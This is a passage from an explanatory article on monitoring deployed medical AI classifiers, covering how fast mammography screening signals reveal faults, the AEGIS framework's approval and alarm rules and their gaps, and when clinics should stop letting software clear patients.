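ATMON's signals probably differ a lot in how quickly they can reveal a fault. The average PRAIM site screened about 1,900 women a month. At the detection rate of radiologists using the software, 6.7 per 1,000, it would find about 13 cancers a month. A fault that halved that number would probably show within two months. But if the software began clearing one in ten of the women whose cancers would otherwise have been found, a single site would need nearly four years to be reasonably sure of detecting the drop.

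The share of mammograms cleared is a much faster signal. If such a site normally clears 59%, the share tagged as normal in PRAIM, chance would rarely move that figure by more than about 2 percentage points in a month. A jump to 65% after the site installed a new scanner would be obvious. It would not show whether the extra women cleared had cancer, but it would be a good reason to have radiologists check.

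### AEGIS and its published limits

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) published limits for AEGIS, a monitoring framework from Sweden's Karolinska Institute, but only as illustrations. They designed it partly because incident reports are unlikely to reveal a gradual loss of accuracy. They cite a review of 943 adverse events involving 823 AI devices in an FDA database, where such a loss does not count as an adverse event.

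One of the AEGIS researchers told Newsbeast that most medical AI is locked after approval and changes only when the manufacturer retrains and checks it. An FDA scheme lets manufacturers agree on permitted changes in advance and then make them without a new application. AEGIS helps manufacturers decide whether to release a retrained model, and separately raises an alarm if the model already in use seems unsafe. The manufacturer and regulators remain responsible for the decision.

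In a demonstration with hospital records of 20,336 patients, the model predicted sepsis. AEGIS tested each retrained version on the same 4,067 patients, whose outcomes it knew. It applied these rules in order:

- Reject the new version if sensitivity is below 65%.
- Send it for clinical review if sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version.
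- Approve it with extra monitoring if between 30% and 70% of the monitored measurements have shifted noticeably, or if there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
- Otherwise, approve it.

The alarm goes off if the current model's sensitivity on new patients falls below 65% or drops 2 to 3 points below its reference value, or if more than 90% of the measurements have shifted.

Afdideh and colleagues ran 11 rounds, some with deliberately damaged data. In the last round, false labels and noise reduced the new version's sensitivity to 42.8%, and the current model failed on the same data. AEGIS rejected the new version and raised an alarm. With neither model safe to use, a hospital would have to go back to relying on clinicians.

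One of the other decisions seems to contradict the rules. A version with 70.2% sensitivity went to clinical review because it was 2.1 points below the first approved version, but AEGIS approved the next version, which had 69.7% sensitivity. The rules also leave a gap, because a shift in 80% of measurements would trigger neither extra monitoring nor the alarm. A hospital should test the rules before relying on them.

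A second demonstration, on outlining brain tumours in scans, showed why a fixed test set is useful but not enough. The model started with scans of patients who had already had treatment, and the researchers later added scans taken before surgery. Between rounds 7 and 11, its score on new scans rose from 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect overlap with the experts' outlines. On the fixed set of treated patients, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.71, and AEGIS rejected the updates. Rejecting them protects patients like those in the fixed set, but it could withhold an improvement from a hospital that mostly sees patients before surgery.

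Verification bias also limits the alarm. AEGIS can measure sensitivity on new patients only if their true diagnoses are available, including for those the model classified as healthy. The demonstrations used datasets that already contained these diagnoses. A clinic that clears patients the model classifies as healthy would have to get their diagnoses from random audits, and until it had enough, only the check for shifted measurements would work.

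### When to stop clearing

A clinic should agree in advance on which signals will lead it to stop using the classifier to clear patients and return to using it only for triage, with clinicians again reviewing the negative results. Some of these signals can appear much later than others.

| Signal | When the clinic can detect it |
|---|---|
| A new scanner, camera, software version or cut-off | Before the change |
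| An unusual change in the scores or the share of people cleared | Days to weeks |
| A rise in prevalence that makes negative results less reassuring | Weeks to months |
| Too many misses in a random audit | Months to years |
| A fall in the number of cases found per 1,000 people | Months to years |
| A rise in interval cancers or registry diagnoses among cleared people | Years |

Planned changes are the easiest to handle. The clinic can test a new software version on stored images with known diagnoses and have clinicians keep reading the negatives until the software passes. Checking a new scanner takes longer because it requires new images. The clinic should also stop clearing people based on the classifier alone if audits stop or many flagged people miss their confirmatory test, because it can no longer tell whether the policy is safe.

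The limits should come from the benefit and harm of treatment. With the further test described earlier, stopping after a negative result was justified only if the remaining chance of disease was less than about 1.5%. At 10% prevalence, the example classifier meets that limit as long as its sensitivity stays above about 91%. If sensitivity stays at 95%, clearing patients after a negative result remains justified up to the 17% prevalence calculated earlier. At that prevalence, about 39% of flags would be correct, compared with 26% at 10% prevalence.

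Negative predictive value would be a poor trigger at 1% prevalence. If sensitivity fell from 95% to 85%, the number of missed cases would triple, but negative predictive value would fall only from 99.93% to 99.78%. Screening programmes should therefore set a limit on the share of ill people they miss, with a stricter limit for the most dangerous forms of the disease.

A clinic also needs enough staff to stop letting the software clear mammograms if a warning signal appears. If an average PRAIM site let the software report 59% of mammograms alone, radiologists would do about 800 to 1,600 readings a month, depending on whether one or two radiologists read each of the rest. Returning to two readers for every woman would raise that to about 3,800. A programme that no longer had those radiologists could not switch back without long delays.
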